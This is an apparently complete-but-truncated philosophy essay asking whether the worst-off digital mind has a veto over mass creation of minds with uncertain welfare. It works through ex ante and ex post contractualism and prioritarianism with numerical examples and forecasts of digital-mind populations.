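# Whether the worst-off digital mind has a veto over its creation: ex ante and ex post claims

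## The choice to create many minds with uncertain welfare

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and has experiences or interests, so its life can go well or badly for it. Nobody has shown that any exist yet, but philosophers have begun to ask what people would owe to such minds, including when deciding whether to create them. Suppose a company could create a very large number of digital minds, each with good odds of a good life and a small chance of a terrible one. Creating any one of them looks like a reasonable bet on that mind's behalf. Creating all of them makes it nearly certain that at least one will have a terrible life, although no particular mind is likely to. Moral philosophers disagree about what the company may do, and much of the disagreement comes from whether they judge the choice by each mind's chances beforehand or by how each life turns out.

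Public policy often involves such choices. A bridge or an airline exposes each person to a tiny risk of death and, across a whole population, will probably kill somebody. Digital minds may differ from these cases in how many of them there could be and in how badly a life could go. Software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that a handful of affordable digital minds could therefore multiply exponentially, or faster, until some other constraint stopped them, and that population changes which take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin also expect that a very rapid population explosion could follow if there are incentives to build conscious AI systems and nothing pushes the other way. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, more speculatively,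 that the welfare of such minds need not stay within the human range, because natural selection tuned the intensity of human pleasure and pain to reproductive success and an engineer could tune it differently. They focus on bliss but allow that misery beyond human experience might also be possible.

### Complaints, prospects and outcomes

*Welfare* is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A *terrible life* is so bad that it would have been better for the mind living it not to exist. An *outcome* is one complete way things could turn out, including every mind's final welfare. A mind's *prospect* is the range of lives it might have, each with its probability. For a mind that nobody has created yet, the relevant prospect is its *conditional prospect*, the lives it might have if it comes to exist. Philosophers dispute whether a merely possible mind has a prospect in any morally interesting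 sense.

A *complaint* is an individual's objection to an option, and it is stronger the worse the option is for that individual compared with the alternative. Some philosophers call complaints claims or objections. Complaints matter most in *contractualism*, the view that an act is wrong if the agent cannot justify it to each individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that the word can also cover any theory that bases morality on agreement. Here it has its narrow sense, the theory that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*.

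Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, identifies two especially important features of Scanlon's theory. First, people may object to a moral principle only on the basis of how it affects them personally, so a thousand people cannot combine their objections into one larger one. Second, nobody can reasonably reject a principle for burdening them when every alternative would burden someone else much more. Together, these features mean that the strongest individual complaint decides whether a principle can reasonably be rejected. Scanlon wanted a morality that protects individuals from being sacrificed for the general good.

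Complaints can be measured ex ante or ex post. An *ex ante* view (Latin for "from before") measures complaints or welfare by individuals' prospects, before anyone knows how things will turn out. Suikkanen describes calculating this by multiplying each burden that might fall on a person by its likelihood, then adding the products. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, similarly defines ex ante contractualism as the view that people should act on principles that satisfy the strongest individual claim, where claims depend on the expected value of a policy for each person. An *ex post* view ("from after") measures complaints or welfare by how individuals fare in each possible outcome. The chooser can apply this view in advance, because she can foresee that somebody will lose badly, without knowing who, and ask how strong that person's complaint will be.

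The ex ante and ex post measures give different answers in a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, which Suikkanen discusses. A virus will kill one million young children unless the authorities produce a vaccine, and they can produce only one of two. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg for life. Vaccine 2 gives each child, independently, a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Ex ante, no child has reason to object to Vaccine 2, as long as avoiding certain paralysis is worth a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Ex post, about 1,000 children will die, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child who loses the use of a leg. Ex post contractualism therefore seems to require Vaccine 1. Frick and Suikkanen both think this is the wrong answer, though ex post contractualists have other cases in which the ex ante answer looks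 worse.

Creating digital minds resembles the vaccine case in its numbers but differs in an important way. The children already exist and will die if the authorities do nothing, whereas nobody is deprived if the digital minds are never created.

*Prioritarianism* is the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is. For a prioritarian, raising a mind's welfare from −100 to −90 does more good than raising another's from 0 to 10, although each mind gains ten units. Prioritarians add up these weighted gains and losses across individuals rather than comparing individuals' complaints as contractualists do. They still have to choose when to measure welfare. An ex ante prioritarian gives the extra weight to minds with poor prospects, while an ex post prioritarian gives it to minds that end up badly off.

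Finally, a *veto* is a complaint that rules out an option however many others would benefit from it. The worst-off mind's misery could count heavily enough to block many projects without giving that mind a veto, if a large enough benefit to others would still outweigh it. The word is a metaphor, since the mind with the supposed veto does not exist when the choice is made. The chooser also cannot tell which mind it will be.

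### A worked example

Someone can create any number of digital minds up to 1,000,000. Each mind has a 0.1% chance of a terrible life, with welfare −100, and a 99.9% chance of a good life, with welfare +10. The risks are independent, so how one mind's life goes doesn't change the odds for any other. (Minds that share one fate, for example because they run on the same flawed design, raise a separate issue.) Every mind counts as a distinct individual. This is a simplification for software, since Shulman and Bostrom point out that an exact copy might be a second instance of the same person. Non-existence counts as 0, although some philosophers doubt that never existing has any welfare level.

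Each mind's expected welfare is then

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−100) = 9.99 − 0.10 = 9.89.

The small risk of misery makes the expected value only 0.11 lower than that of a guaranteed good life. With these two welfare levels, the expected value stays above zero until the risk of a terrible life reaches one in eleven, so the risk in the example is far below the level at which creation becomes a bad bet for the mind itself.

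The chance that at least one mind has a terrible life behaves differently. Each mind avoids such a life with probability 0.999. If the risks to *N* minds are independent, the probability that all of them avoid it is 0.999^*N*, so the probability that at least one does not is 1 − 0.999^*N*.

| Minds created | Chance that at least one has a terrible life | Expected number of terrible lives | Expected welfare of each mind |
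|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 9.89 |
| 100 | about 9.5% | 0.1 | 9.89 |
| 1,000 | about 63% | 1 | 9.89 |
| 10,000 | about 99.995% | 10 | 9.89 |
| 1,000,000 | indistinguishable from 100% | 1,000 | 9.89 |

If each mind independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a terrible life, the chance that at least one mind has such a life passes one half at 693 minds. With a million minds, the chance that none does is less than 10^-430, and the number of terrible lives will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100.

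The right-hand column is the same in every row, so someone who looks only at each mind's prospect sees the same gamble whether the creator makes one mind or a million. The worst possible life is also −100 in every row, but the probability that at least one mind will live it rises with the number of minds. A person who simply adds up welfare would favor creation at any size. In the typical million-mind outcome, 999,000 good lives contribute 9,990,000 units and 1,000 terrible ones subtract 100,000.

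### How many digital minds there may be, and how they may fare

The 0.1% risk and the welfare levels are stipulations, not estimates, chosen to make the arithmetic easy and the conflict plain. Researchers have tried to forecast this kind of situation, in which people create huge numbers of minds with uncertain welfare.

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, professional forecasters and philosophers. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told respondents to consider only those with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median estimate was 90% that such minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will ever create one. The median estimate for the chance of creation was 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050.

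Caviola and Saad then asked how fast the population would grow, assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were that the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of a million humans within two years, a billion within five and a trillion within ten. A minority expected much slower growth, and the average answer for a billion was 89 years, even excluding respondents who said "never". Total welfare capacity depends on the capacity of each mind as well as the number of minds, so a single mind with an enormous capacity could equal thousands of people. Most respondents doubted that such minds would matter much in the first decade (the median share of total welfare from minds with over 1,000 times human capacity was 7.5%), so the forecast growth presumably comes mostly from an increase in the number of minds.

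Fifty-two respondents rated the expected net welfare of all digital minds, ten years after the first one, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median was 5 and the mean 4.4, and about a fifth expected a negative total. Optimists pointed out that designers could build minds to be happy, and that happier minds might work better and sell better. Pessimists expected developers to neglect welfare and users to mistreat systems they regarded as tools, and some worried about suffering during training. None of this gives the chance that a particular mind would have a terrible life, because the total could be positive even if a great many lives were terrible, as the million-mind example shows.

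Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already think digital minds are likely or important. Their respondents also disagreed about what share of digital minds humans would create intentionally. The median answer was 37%, but one cluster answered almost none and another almost all. In the worked example, the creator knows what she is creating, but many actual digital minds might arise as by-products, without anyone having weighed their prospects.

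*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), produced for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how many digital minds there may be. Shiller set consciousness aside and counted AI systems that show enough of five observable traits, such as consistent goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn and change. One method projected how many people or firms would adopt each possible use, from virtual friends to military drones. Its median estimate is 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The mean for 2050 is much higher, at 12.1 billion, because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous populations. The abstract gives "hundreds of millions" for 2050, which is lower than the median in the tables, but Shiller puts the uncertainty at several orders of magnitude.

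The other method started from computing power. Shiller projected the world's stock of AI chips, assumed that a small share of it would run digital minds, and divided by the computation one mind needs, which is mostly guesswork. With moderate growth in chips and a share of 0.01%, there would be room for 2.24 billion digital minds in 2045 if each needs about as much computation as a small language model, but only about 3.1 million if each needs as much as one common estimate for the human brain.

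This spread matters less than the risk to each mind. Even on Shiller's most conservative projection for chips, with the same 0.01% share and a brain-sized mind, there would be roughly 10,000 minds in 2045. If each had an independent 0.1% risk of a terrible life, it would be all but certain that at least one would have such a life. If the risk were instead one in a billion, a million minds would bring only a 0.1% chance that any of them fared terribly, and the problem would mostly disappear. That risk cannot be estimated from Shiller's count or the survey's welfare ratings. Shiller's count also includes systems that may have no welfare, and Shiller suspects that the most numerous kinds will be those whose status as minds is most debatable.

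In the example, a creator who makes a million minds gives each a prospect worth 9.89 on the stipulated scale, and can be practically sure that about a thousand of them will have lives that are worse for them than not existing. Better forecasts would not answer the moral question of whether the near-certainty that some mind will suffer terribly counts against creation in a way that each mind's small risk does not.

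## The ex post contractualist case for a veto

An ex post contractualist thinks that the near-certainty that at least one mind will have a terrible life counts against creating the minds, however small the risk to each. Contractualists developed this view for people who already exist and face risks such as those from imperfect vaccines, so extending it to creation takes an extra step. The argument applies to the million minds of the worked example as follows.

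1. If the creator makes the minds, at least one of them will almost certainly have a terrible life, with welfare −100.
2. That mind will be able to say, on its own behalf, that it would have been better for it never to exist. Its complaint has a strength of 100, because it will have lived a terrible life and not merely run a 0.1% risk of one.
3. If the creator makes no minds, nobody left uncreated can complain as strongly. A mind that never exists has either no complaint or a complaint about missing a good life, which is worth 10.
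4. Complaints do not add up, so the 999,000 or so minds that would have had good lives cannot combine theirs to outweigh the one complaint of 100.
5. So unless somebody who already exists has an equally strong complaint against leaving the minds uncreated, the creator cannot justify creating them to each individual, and creating them is wrong.

Philosophers dispute whether a mind that never exists can have a complaint, but step 3 does not depend on the answer, since 10 is less than 100 either way. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, takes the simpler view that a person who is never created is not around to object. But he would not settle questions of creation by complaints alone. If someone can create either a person with a very good life or a different person with a barely good one, neither choice gives anybody a complaint, yet he thinks she ought to create the person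 with the better life. He therefore also counts the overall value of the outcome, and holds that people have some reason to create good lives. The five steps give the verdict of ex post contractualism when complaints alone decide the matter.

Contractualists disagree about step 2, and Scanlon has changed his view of it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* he took the ex post view. As Suikkanen explains, he distrusted appeals to people's prospects because they seem to support rules such as choosing a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. Almost everybody would gain from the new medical knowledge, so the rule gives each person good prospects, but most people still think it would be wrong to experiment on the unwilling few.

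In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), Scanlon departed from this position and argued that the risk of harm should sometimes count ex ante. He was discussing an objection to his account of responsibility, which he attributed to the way contractualism handles risk. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger notes that Scanlon credited an early version of Frick's article for the change. Suikkanen lists Scanlon among those who have endorsed the ex ante view, although Scanlon endorsed it only for some cases. Defenders of a veto can therefore no longer appeal to Scanlon's authority and must rely on the arguments that other ex post contractualists have given.

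### Whether it matters who the victim is

An obvious reply to step 2 is that, at the moment of choice, no mind faces more than a 0.1% risk, so nobody has a complaint of 100. The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz answered this kind of reply in 1998 with a case that Suikkanen retells. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it and be seriously injured. A villager can remove the mine, but the weather is bad and she will catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. If each labourer may complain only about a 1% risk, each complaint is a tenth as strong as the villager's, and she may leave the mine where it is. Reibetanz thought this was the wrong answer. Everybody knows that one labourer will be injured, and not knowing which one has no bearing on how much the injury matters, so the unlucky labourer's complaint should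 count in full.

In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger makes a similar point with 26 hostages in glass boxes. Someone must choose whether a villain fires at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose heavy glass will save the hostages but leave them with permanent scars that lower their welfare from 10 to 9.5. If the chooser can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will protect her, because death is far worse for her than scars are for anyone else. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box, so firing at that box gives each an expected welfare of about 9.62, compared with 9.52 for firing at the others. An ex ante contractualist must then let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change which choice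 is right.

In the minefield and glass-box cases, there is already a fact about who the victim will be. With digital minds, there may be no such fact. If random events while the minds are running determine which of them fares badly, nobody could identify the victim in advance, even with complete information. Otsuka argues in *Risking Life and Limb* that the case for preventing the greater harm holds even then.

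Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, sets out the cases on which Otsuka relies. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen, and the government can stop it either in a way that will take the leg of a Florida man, Bob Johnson, or in a way that will kill exactly one of forty million Californians. In one version, the Californian who will die has a genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who that person is. In another, a giant roulette wheel picks the victim by a fundamentally random process. Otsuka thinks the government should sacrifice Bob Johnson's leg in both versions.

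Steuwer agrees about the predisposition but not about the wheel. "The Californian with the predisposition" picks out one particular living person, to whom alone the president could address an apology, whereas "whoever the ball hits" picks out nobody until the ball lands. Because contractualists want to justify their acts to each person, Steuwer concludes that a complaint has its full strength only if it belongs to some particular person, though nobody needs to be able to name that person yet. If he is right, step 2 fails for digital minds whose fates are random, because before creation there is no particular mind that the creator is condemning to a terrible life.

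An ex post contractualist can answer that the victim will be a particular individual by the time it suffers. Steuwer stresses that contractualists care whether a justification is available, not whether anyone delivers it, which is why he thinks it makes no difference if we can't name the victim. So it isn't obvious why there must already be someone to justify the act to when the choice is made. But this answer extends the idea of "justifying an act to someone" beyond Reibetanz's minefield case, where all one hundred labourers are alive and one of them will be hurt.

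### Three ways to handle uncertainty

A creator who makes a million minds can treat it as certain that at least one will have a terrible life. If the creator makes a hundred, the chance is only 9.5%, and an ex post contractualist has to decide how much weight to give a complaint that may never arise.

The crudest answer is to ignore the uncertainty. Rüger calls this the naive approach and knows of nobody who defends it. On this approach, a 10% risk of being killed would count as heavily as certain death. A creator could not make even one mind with a one-in-a-trillion chance of misery unless somebody had an equally strong complaint against not making it. A variant gives the victim a complaint only if the harm occurs, so it cannot guide someone who must choose beforehand.

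Reibetanz's own rule was more careful. She gave a complaint its full strength only when someone is certain to suffer the harm, and otherwise let each person complain about their own small risk. Rüger objects that certainty cannot matter this much. Suppose a villain loads one bullet into a six-chamber gun, points it at each of six people in turn and pulls the trigger once each time. Exactly one person will die, so that person's complaint counts in full. Now add a minute chance that the gun misfires. Because the death is no longer certain, each person can complain only about a risk of about one in six. Similarly, if a million digital minds each had a 0.1% risk of faring badly, the minuscule chance that all of them fare well would leave each with a complaint only about that 0.1% risk.

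To remove this jump, Otsuka discounts a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, rather than the chance that a given individual will. Rüger illustrates the method with 1,000 people, each of whom faces either an independent 99% risk of losing a leg or an independent 0.1% risk of death. If they face the risk of death, there is a 63% chance that somebody dies. The chooser should therefore compare 63% of a complaint against death with a practically undiscounted complaint against losing a leg. Rüger thinks the complaint against death is still stronger, but if the risk of death were low enough, the complaint against losing a leg would be stronger.

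Rüger nonetheless finds two faults in Otsuka's method. Otsuka also holds that the first death matters no more than each additional one. A chance that nobody dies can then offset a chance that several people do, so the strength of the complaint depends on the expected number of victims. Rüger tests this with a choice between one person certainly losing a leg and a one-in-a-million risk that a million people all die together. The expected number of deaths is one, so the method produces a full complaint against death, and the chooser must let the one person lose the leg, even though almost certainly nobody would have died. Rüger thinks that a contractualist should shrink the complaint to a millionth of its strength and save the leg. He accepts that some people will prefer Otsuka's verdict, but it depends on adding up losses across people, which contractualists set out to avoid.

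The other fault appears when people may suffer different harms. Suppose the terrible lives in a batch of 1,000 digital minds could take any of a hundred distinct but equally bad forms. The chance that some mind suffers a given form is about 1%, so each complaint, discounted separately, shrinks from 100 to about 1. But the chance that some mind suffers at least one of the forms is still 63%, and the creator should surely worry about that chance.

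Rüger's solution is to compare options by their *expected strongest complaint*. For each option, the chooser finds the strongest complaint that anyone would have in each possible outcome, then averages these complaints, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. She may choose an option if its expected strongest complaint is no stronger than that of the alternative.

To see the averaging at work, add to the worked example a 1% chance for each mind of a milder terrible life, at −20. Among 100 minds, there is a 9.5% chance that the worst life is at −100 and a 57.4% chance that the worst is at −20. The expected strongest complaint is therefore

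0.095 × 100 + 0.574 × 20 = about 21.

Discounting the two harms separately would have given complaints of 9.5 and 12.7, and the stronger complaint understates how likely it is that some mind will have serious grounds to object.

The rule considers only the worst-off individual in each outcome and ignores everyone else who fares just as badly. Steuwer argues that this is a problem for ex post contractualists in general. A death is as great a loss to the person who dies whether or not others die too, and it is odd for a theory that emphasizes respect for separate persons to give the second victim less weight than the first. He shows that a contractualist cannot both discount the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that anyone is harmed and treat all risks with the same expected number of deaths alike. Rüger's rule discounts the complaint in this way, so it does not treat all such risks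 alike.

### How many minds the rule allows

In the original example every terrible life is at −100, so the calculation is short. The strongest complaint is 100 in any outcome that contains a terrible life and 0 in any outcome that does not. The expected strongest complaint against creating *N* minds is therefore

100 × (1 − 0.999^*N*).

This comes to 0.1 for one mind, about 63 for 1,000 and nearly 100 for 10,000.

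Whether the creator may go ahead depends on the expected strongest complaint against not creating the minds. Suppose somebody now alive will lose 50 units of welfare if the minds are never made, perhaps because they would have found a treatment for her illness. The creator may then make 692 minds, since the expected strongest complaint against doing so is 49.96, but not 693, since that complaint rises to 50.01. A stronger complaint against not creating the minds would raise this limit, and a weaker one would lower it.

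| Strongest complaint against not creating | Most minds the creator may make |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 105 |
| 50 | 692 |
| 90 | 2,301 |
| 100 or more | any number |

If nobody alive had a complaint but an uncreated mind could complain about missing a good life, the limit would be about 105 minds, because a good life is worth 10.

Whether the worst-off mind has a veto thus depends on how much any one person would lose if the minds were not created. The creator may make at most five minds if a billion people would each lose half a unit without them, but it may make a million if a single person would lose 100. The complaint against not creating the minds may also be uncertain, and then the creator has to average it in the same way. If there is a 30% chance that somebody will lose 100 without the minds, the expected complaint is 30 and the limit is 356 minds.

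The veto is absolute only when nobody has a complaint against leaving the minds uncreated. In that case the creator may not make even one mind with a 0.1% risk, because the complaint of 0.1 against creating it is greater than zero. Reducing the risk would not help unless it fell to zero. A similar argument would threaten to rule out having children, since every child faces some chance of a terrible life. But when someone has a complaint against not creating the minds, reducing the risk can greatly increase the number the creator may make. With a complaint of 50 against not creating and a one-in-a-billion risk to each mind, the limit rises to about 693 million minds.

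Steuwer's worry about later victims is especially serious at this scale. Going from 10,000 minds to a million raises the expected number of terrible lives from 10 to 1,000, but it raises the expected strongest complaint by less than 0.005. So if the strongest complaint in a project's favor is enough to justify creating 10,000 minds, the rule gives almost no reason to stop there. Scanlon allowed numbers to break ties when the strongest complaints on each side are equal, but philosophers contest his argument for this, and the tie-breaker would help only when the two complaints match exactly.

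### When everyone would prefer the gamble

Rüger regards one kind of case as arguably the most challenging for his view. Suppose that 1,010,000 people will either each face an independent 99% chance of losing a leg, or each face an independent 0.1% chance of dying. About 999,900 people would lose a leg under the first risk, and about 1,010 would die under the second. If a healthy life is worth 10, a life with one leg 8 and death 0, each person's expected welfare is 8.02 under the first risk and 9.99 under the second. As in Frick's vaccine case, everybody would choose the small risk of death for themselves, but an ex post contractualist has to impose the risk of losing a leg.

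This violates *Weak Ex Ante Pareto*, the principle that if one option has higher expected welfare for everyone affected, the chooser ought to take it. Rüger concedes that rejecting the principle is very hard to accept, since it means overriding the presumed consent of everyone the chooser is acting for.

The same conflict arises over digital minds. Suppose a patient will lose 50 unless a creator makes a batch of 1,000 minds. If a mind nobody has created can have a prospect at all, each mind's prospect is worth 9.89, compared with 0 for non-existence. Everyone affected then has better prospects if the minds are created, yet the expected strongest complaint against creating them is 63, and Rüger's rule forbids it.

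Rüger argues that a contractualist who keeps Weak Ex Ante Pareto has to give up a principle he finds much harder to doubt. According to this principle, *Weak Stochastic Dominance*, if someone ought to choose every possible outcome of option A over every possible outcome of option B, she ought to choose option A. To apply it, Rüger links the risks so that the totals are fixed. Under one option exactly 1,010 people will die, under the other exactly 999,900 will lose a leg, and the only uncertainty is who they will be. (If the risks were independent, there would be a tiny chance that nobody dies, so the principle would need slight strengthening.) Once the victims are known, a contractualist who refuses to add up complaints will not let 1,010 people die to save other people's legs, whoever the victims are. So a contractualist who chooses the risk to life knows in advance that she will later wish,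 by the standards of her own theory, that she had chosen the risk to legs. She might even be willing to pay, or to let someone suffer an extra harm, to reverse her decision.

Rüger thinks this is irrational, and that a contractualist who has to abandon one of the two principles should abandon Weak Ex Ante Pareto. He adds that other respectable theories, including ex post versions of egalitarianism and prioritarianism, also violate that principle. Frick, whose opposing theory keeps it, denies that someone who did the right thing given what she knew has anything to regret when she learns who the victims are.

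Regret is also not a problem for a person who thinks that 999,900 legs are worth more than 1,010 lives, and who would therefore let the 1,010 die even if she knew their names. Rüger admits that he does not find this choice wholly implausible. He concludes that both kinds of contractualism have awkward results because neither allows complaints to be added up, and that counting awkward cases cannot settle the dispute between them.

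An ex post contractualist still has to decide what to do about the risks that nearly everyone agrees to. One option is to hold that these risks are wrong, which Rüger finds implausible as a general policy. Another is to argue that the benefits of a risky practice such as driving add up, over each person's lifetime, to something large enough to answer the complaint of a person who dies on the road. Rüger doubts that they do, and the argument would not help in the leg case anyway. He thinks it is more promising to let other moral reasons override complaints, or to allow some adding-up across people.

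Both concessions would weaken the veto, though not equally. If the overall value of an outcome can override complaints, or if complaints simply add up, the good lives in the typical million-mind outcome far outweigh the terrible ones, and the worst-off mind's complaint does not prevent creation. But Rüger favors a more limited kind of adding-up. On his account, if one person has a much stronger claim than anyone whose interests conflict with hers, her claim wins, and otherwise the chooser should bring about the best outcome. This would probably let the 999,900 legs outweigh the 1,010 lives, since losing a leg is bad enough to compare with death. It might still let a complaint of 100 defeat any number of missed good lives worth 10 each. If a great many existing people would each lose 50 without the digital minds, their claims might be close enough in strength to the worst-off mind's for their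 number to matter, and the creator could go ahead.

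## Why ex post prioritarians give the worst-off extra weight but no veto

Prioritarians add up weighted welfare as a basic part of their view, whereas contractualists who let complaints add up usually do so reluctantly, to escape hard cases. An ex post prioritarian can therefore give a terrible life far more weight than its welfare level alone would suggest and still conclude that enough good lives outweigh it.

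For prioritarians, the value of a person's welfare does not depend on how anyone else fares, as Voorhoeve (2015) explains in *Introduction to the Symposium on Equality Versus Priority*. Derek Parfit compared this to mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they are, whether or not anyone is below them. Likewise, a mind at −100 gets the same extra weight whether it is alone or surrounded by a million happy minds. Parfit (1997) stresses in *Equality and Priority* that the units measure benefits to people, not resources, so this weight is separate from the fact that money does more good for the poor than for the rich.

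To apply the view to risky choices, the chooser needs a function *g* that turns each mind's final welfare into moral value. Nebel (2017), in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, requires *g* to be strictly increasing and strictly concave, so more welfare always adds value, but each further unit adds less than the one before. For each possible outcome, the chooser applies *g* to the welfare of every mind that exists in it and adds up the results. She then averages these totals, weighted by probability, and picks the option with the highest average. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, call this final-utility prioritarianism.

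### The million minds again

One convenient function is *g*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*aw*), where *w* is a mind's welfare, e is about 2.718 and *a* sets how much priority the worse off receive. It gives a life at welfare 0 a value of 0, the same as not creating a mind. The weight of an extra unit of welfare doubles each time welfare falls by about 14 units if *a* = 0.05, or by about 10 units if *a* = 0.07.

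With *a* = 0.05, a good life at +10 has a value of 0.393 and a terrible life at −100 has a value of −147.4. At the odds in the example, creating a mind adds

0.999 × 0.393 − 0.001 × 147.4 = about +0.25.

The prioritarian favors creation. With *a* = 0.07, the same sum is

0.999 × 0.503 − 0.001 × 1,095.6 = about −0.59,

and she opposes it. The verdict changes just above *a* = 0.061.

| Priority (*a*) | Value of a good life | Value of a terrible life | Good lives needed to outweigh one terrible life | Value each mind adds |
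|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (plain sum of welfare) | 10 | −100 | 11 | +9.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.393 | −147.4 | 375 | +0.25 |
| 0.061 | 0.457 | −444.9 | 975 | +0.01 |
| 0.07 | 0.503 | −1,095.6 | 2,177 | −0.59 |

The sizes of the values can't be compared between rows, because changing *a* changes the units, so the fourth column is the relevant one. On average, the example has 999 good lives for every terrible one. That is enough for someone who thinks 375 good lives make up for a terrible one, but not for someone who requires 2,177.

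A prioritarian who opposes creation at *a* = 0.07 would drop her objection if the creator lowered the minds' risk from 1 in 1,000 to below about 1 in 2,177. An ex post contractualist would still object if nobody had a complaint against leaving the minds uncreated.

The verdict is also very sensitive to how bad a terrible life is. At *a* = 0.05, creation becomes wrong if the terrible life has a welfare of −120 instead of −100, even though this change lowers each mind's expected welfare only from 9.89 to 9.87. This matters if Shulman and Bostrom are right that engineered minds could have experiences outside the human range, because deeper misery would soon dominate the calculation while greater bliss would hardly affect it.

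With this function, greater bliss sometimes cannot make up for the risk of misery. No life, however good, can be worth more than 1, and at *a* = 0.07 the 0.1% risk of misery subtracts 1.096. So the creator should not make the minds, however wonderful each good life would be. This is close to a veto, but it comes from the exponential formula and not from prioritarianism as such. With a concave function that has no upper bound, a good enough life could always make up for the risk.

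### The number of minds

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so creating a million minds adds a million times as much expected value as creating one. At *a* = 0.05 the total is about +246,000, and at *a* = 0.07 it is about −593,000. Creating any number of such minds is therefore an improvement if creating one is, but if creating one is wrong, creating a million is a million times worse.

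Under ex post contractualism, the expected strongest complaint grows with the number of minds created, so a creator may be allowed to make a few but not many. Prioritarians, by contrast, count the thousandth terrible life as much as the first, so Steuwer's worry that later victims get too little weight does not apply to their view.

The number of minds can still affect a prioritarian's decision if people who already exist would benefit from the minds' creation. Suppose *a* = 0.07 and a patient's welfare will fall by 50 unless the creator makes the minds. If the patient would fall from 0 to −50, preventing this is worth about 32.1, which is enough to justify creating 54 minds, each worth −0.59. If she would fall from 60 to 10, preventing it is worth only 0.48, which doesn't justify creating even one. Under the expected-strongest-complaint rule, the creator could make 692 minds in either case,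 because a complaint depends on how much a person loses and not on how badly off she is.

### Absolute priority and the return of the veto

For any finite *a*, enough good lives outweigh a terrible one, though the number needed rises very quickly with *a*. Above about *a* = 0.135, one life at −100 outweighs 999,999 lives at +10, and above about 0.206 it outweighs a billion. The worst-off mind has a veto only in the limit, as *a* grows without bound.

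That limit is a rule called *leximin*, which gives absolute priority to the worst off. Under leximin, we compare two outcomes by how their worst-off members fare. If those are equally badly off, we compare the next worst off, and so on up the scale. Since even a tiny probability of a terrible life outweighs everything else once *a* is large enough, a prioritarian at the limit must refuse to create even one mind that has any chance of a terrible life, which gives the worst-off mind a veto.

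Few prioritarians would give the worst-off absolute priority. Suppose one person is at −100 and a billion others are at −99, and we can either raise the one to −99 or raise all the others to +10. Leximin requires us to help the one and leave the billion in misery. Prioritarians can refuse, because they hold that a unit of welfare matters more, but not infinitely more, when it goes to someone worse off. A defender of the veto therefore needs a reason for absolute priority beyond the claim that benefits to the worse off matter more.

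### What a new life must be worth

Prioritarians did not design their view for choices about how many individuals will exist, such as whether to create a million minds or none. Parfit's 1997 article compares outcomes that contain the same people. One of Nebel's cases involves two possible children, exactly one of whom will be born. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's *Priority or Equality for Possible People?* also varies who will exist but not how many.

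When the number of lives is fixed, adding a constant to *g* changes every option's total by the same amount, so dropping the 1 from the formula to get *g*(*w*) = −e^(−*aw*) doesn't affect any ranking. When the number varies, dropping the 1 gives every life a negative value, so creating a mind makes the outcome worse even if its happiness is guaranteed. At *a* = 0.05, each mind in the example would subtract about 0.75 instead of adding 0.25.

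So choosing the zero point is a moral decision. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, following the legal scholar Matthew Adler, set it at a life that is neither better nor worse for the person living it than never having existed. The worked example does the same.

Even with that zero in place, a prioritarian may doubt that every life above it makes the outcome better. A plain sum of welfare already leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Priority makes this conclusion easier to reach because the first units of welfare count most. At *a* = 0.05, 21 lives at +1 outweigh one life at +100, whereas a plain sum requires more than 100 such lives.

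To resist this conclusion, some philosophers introduce a *critical level*, a level of welfare above zero that a new life must exceed to count as an improvement. If the critical level is *c*, a life at *w* adds *g*(*w*) − *g*(*c*). At *a* = 0.05, each mind's gamble in the worked example is worth the same as a guaranteed life at about 5.6. Any critical level above that turns the verdict against creation, without any change in the risk or in how much priority the badly off receive. (At *a* = 0.07, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed life at about −6.6, so creation fails without any critical level.)

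With a positive critical level, creating some lives counts as bad even though they are good for those who live them. With *a* = 0.05 and a critical level of 5, creating about 3,700 minds at +4 would be as bad as creating one at −100. That seems hard to accept for digital minds, since none of the 3,700 would have any reason to regret existing. But if the level is zero, adding enough barely happy minds can justify a great deal of misery, and anyone with enough hardware could add them.

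### Caution on behalf of a single mind

Suppose the creator can make only one mind. At *a* = 0.07, an ex post prioritarian still opposes creating it, valuing its creation at −0.59, even though the mind's expected welfare is 9.89 and nobody else is affected. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) raise an influential objection to this kind of caution in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*.

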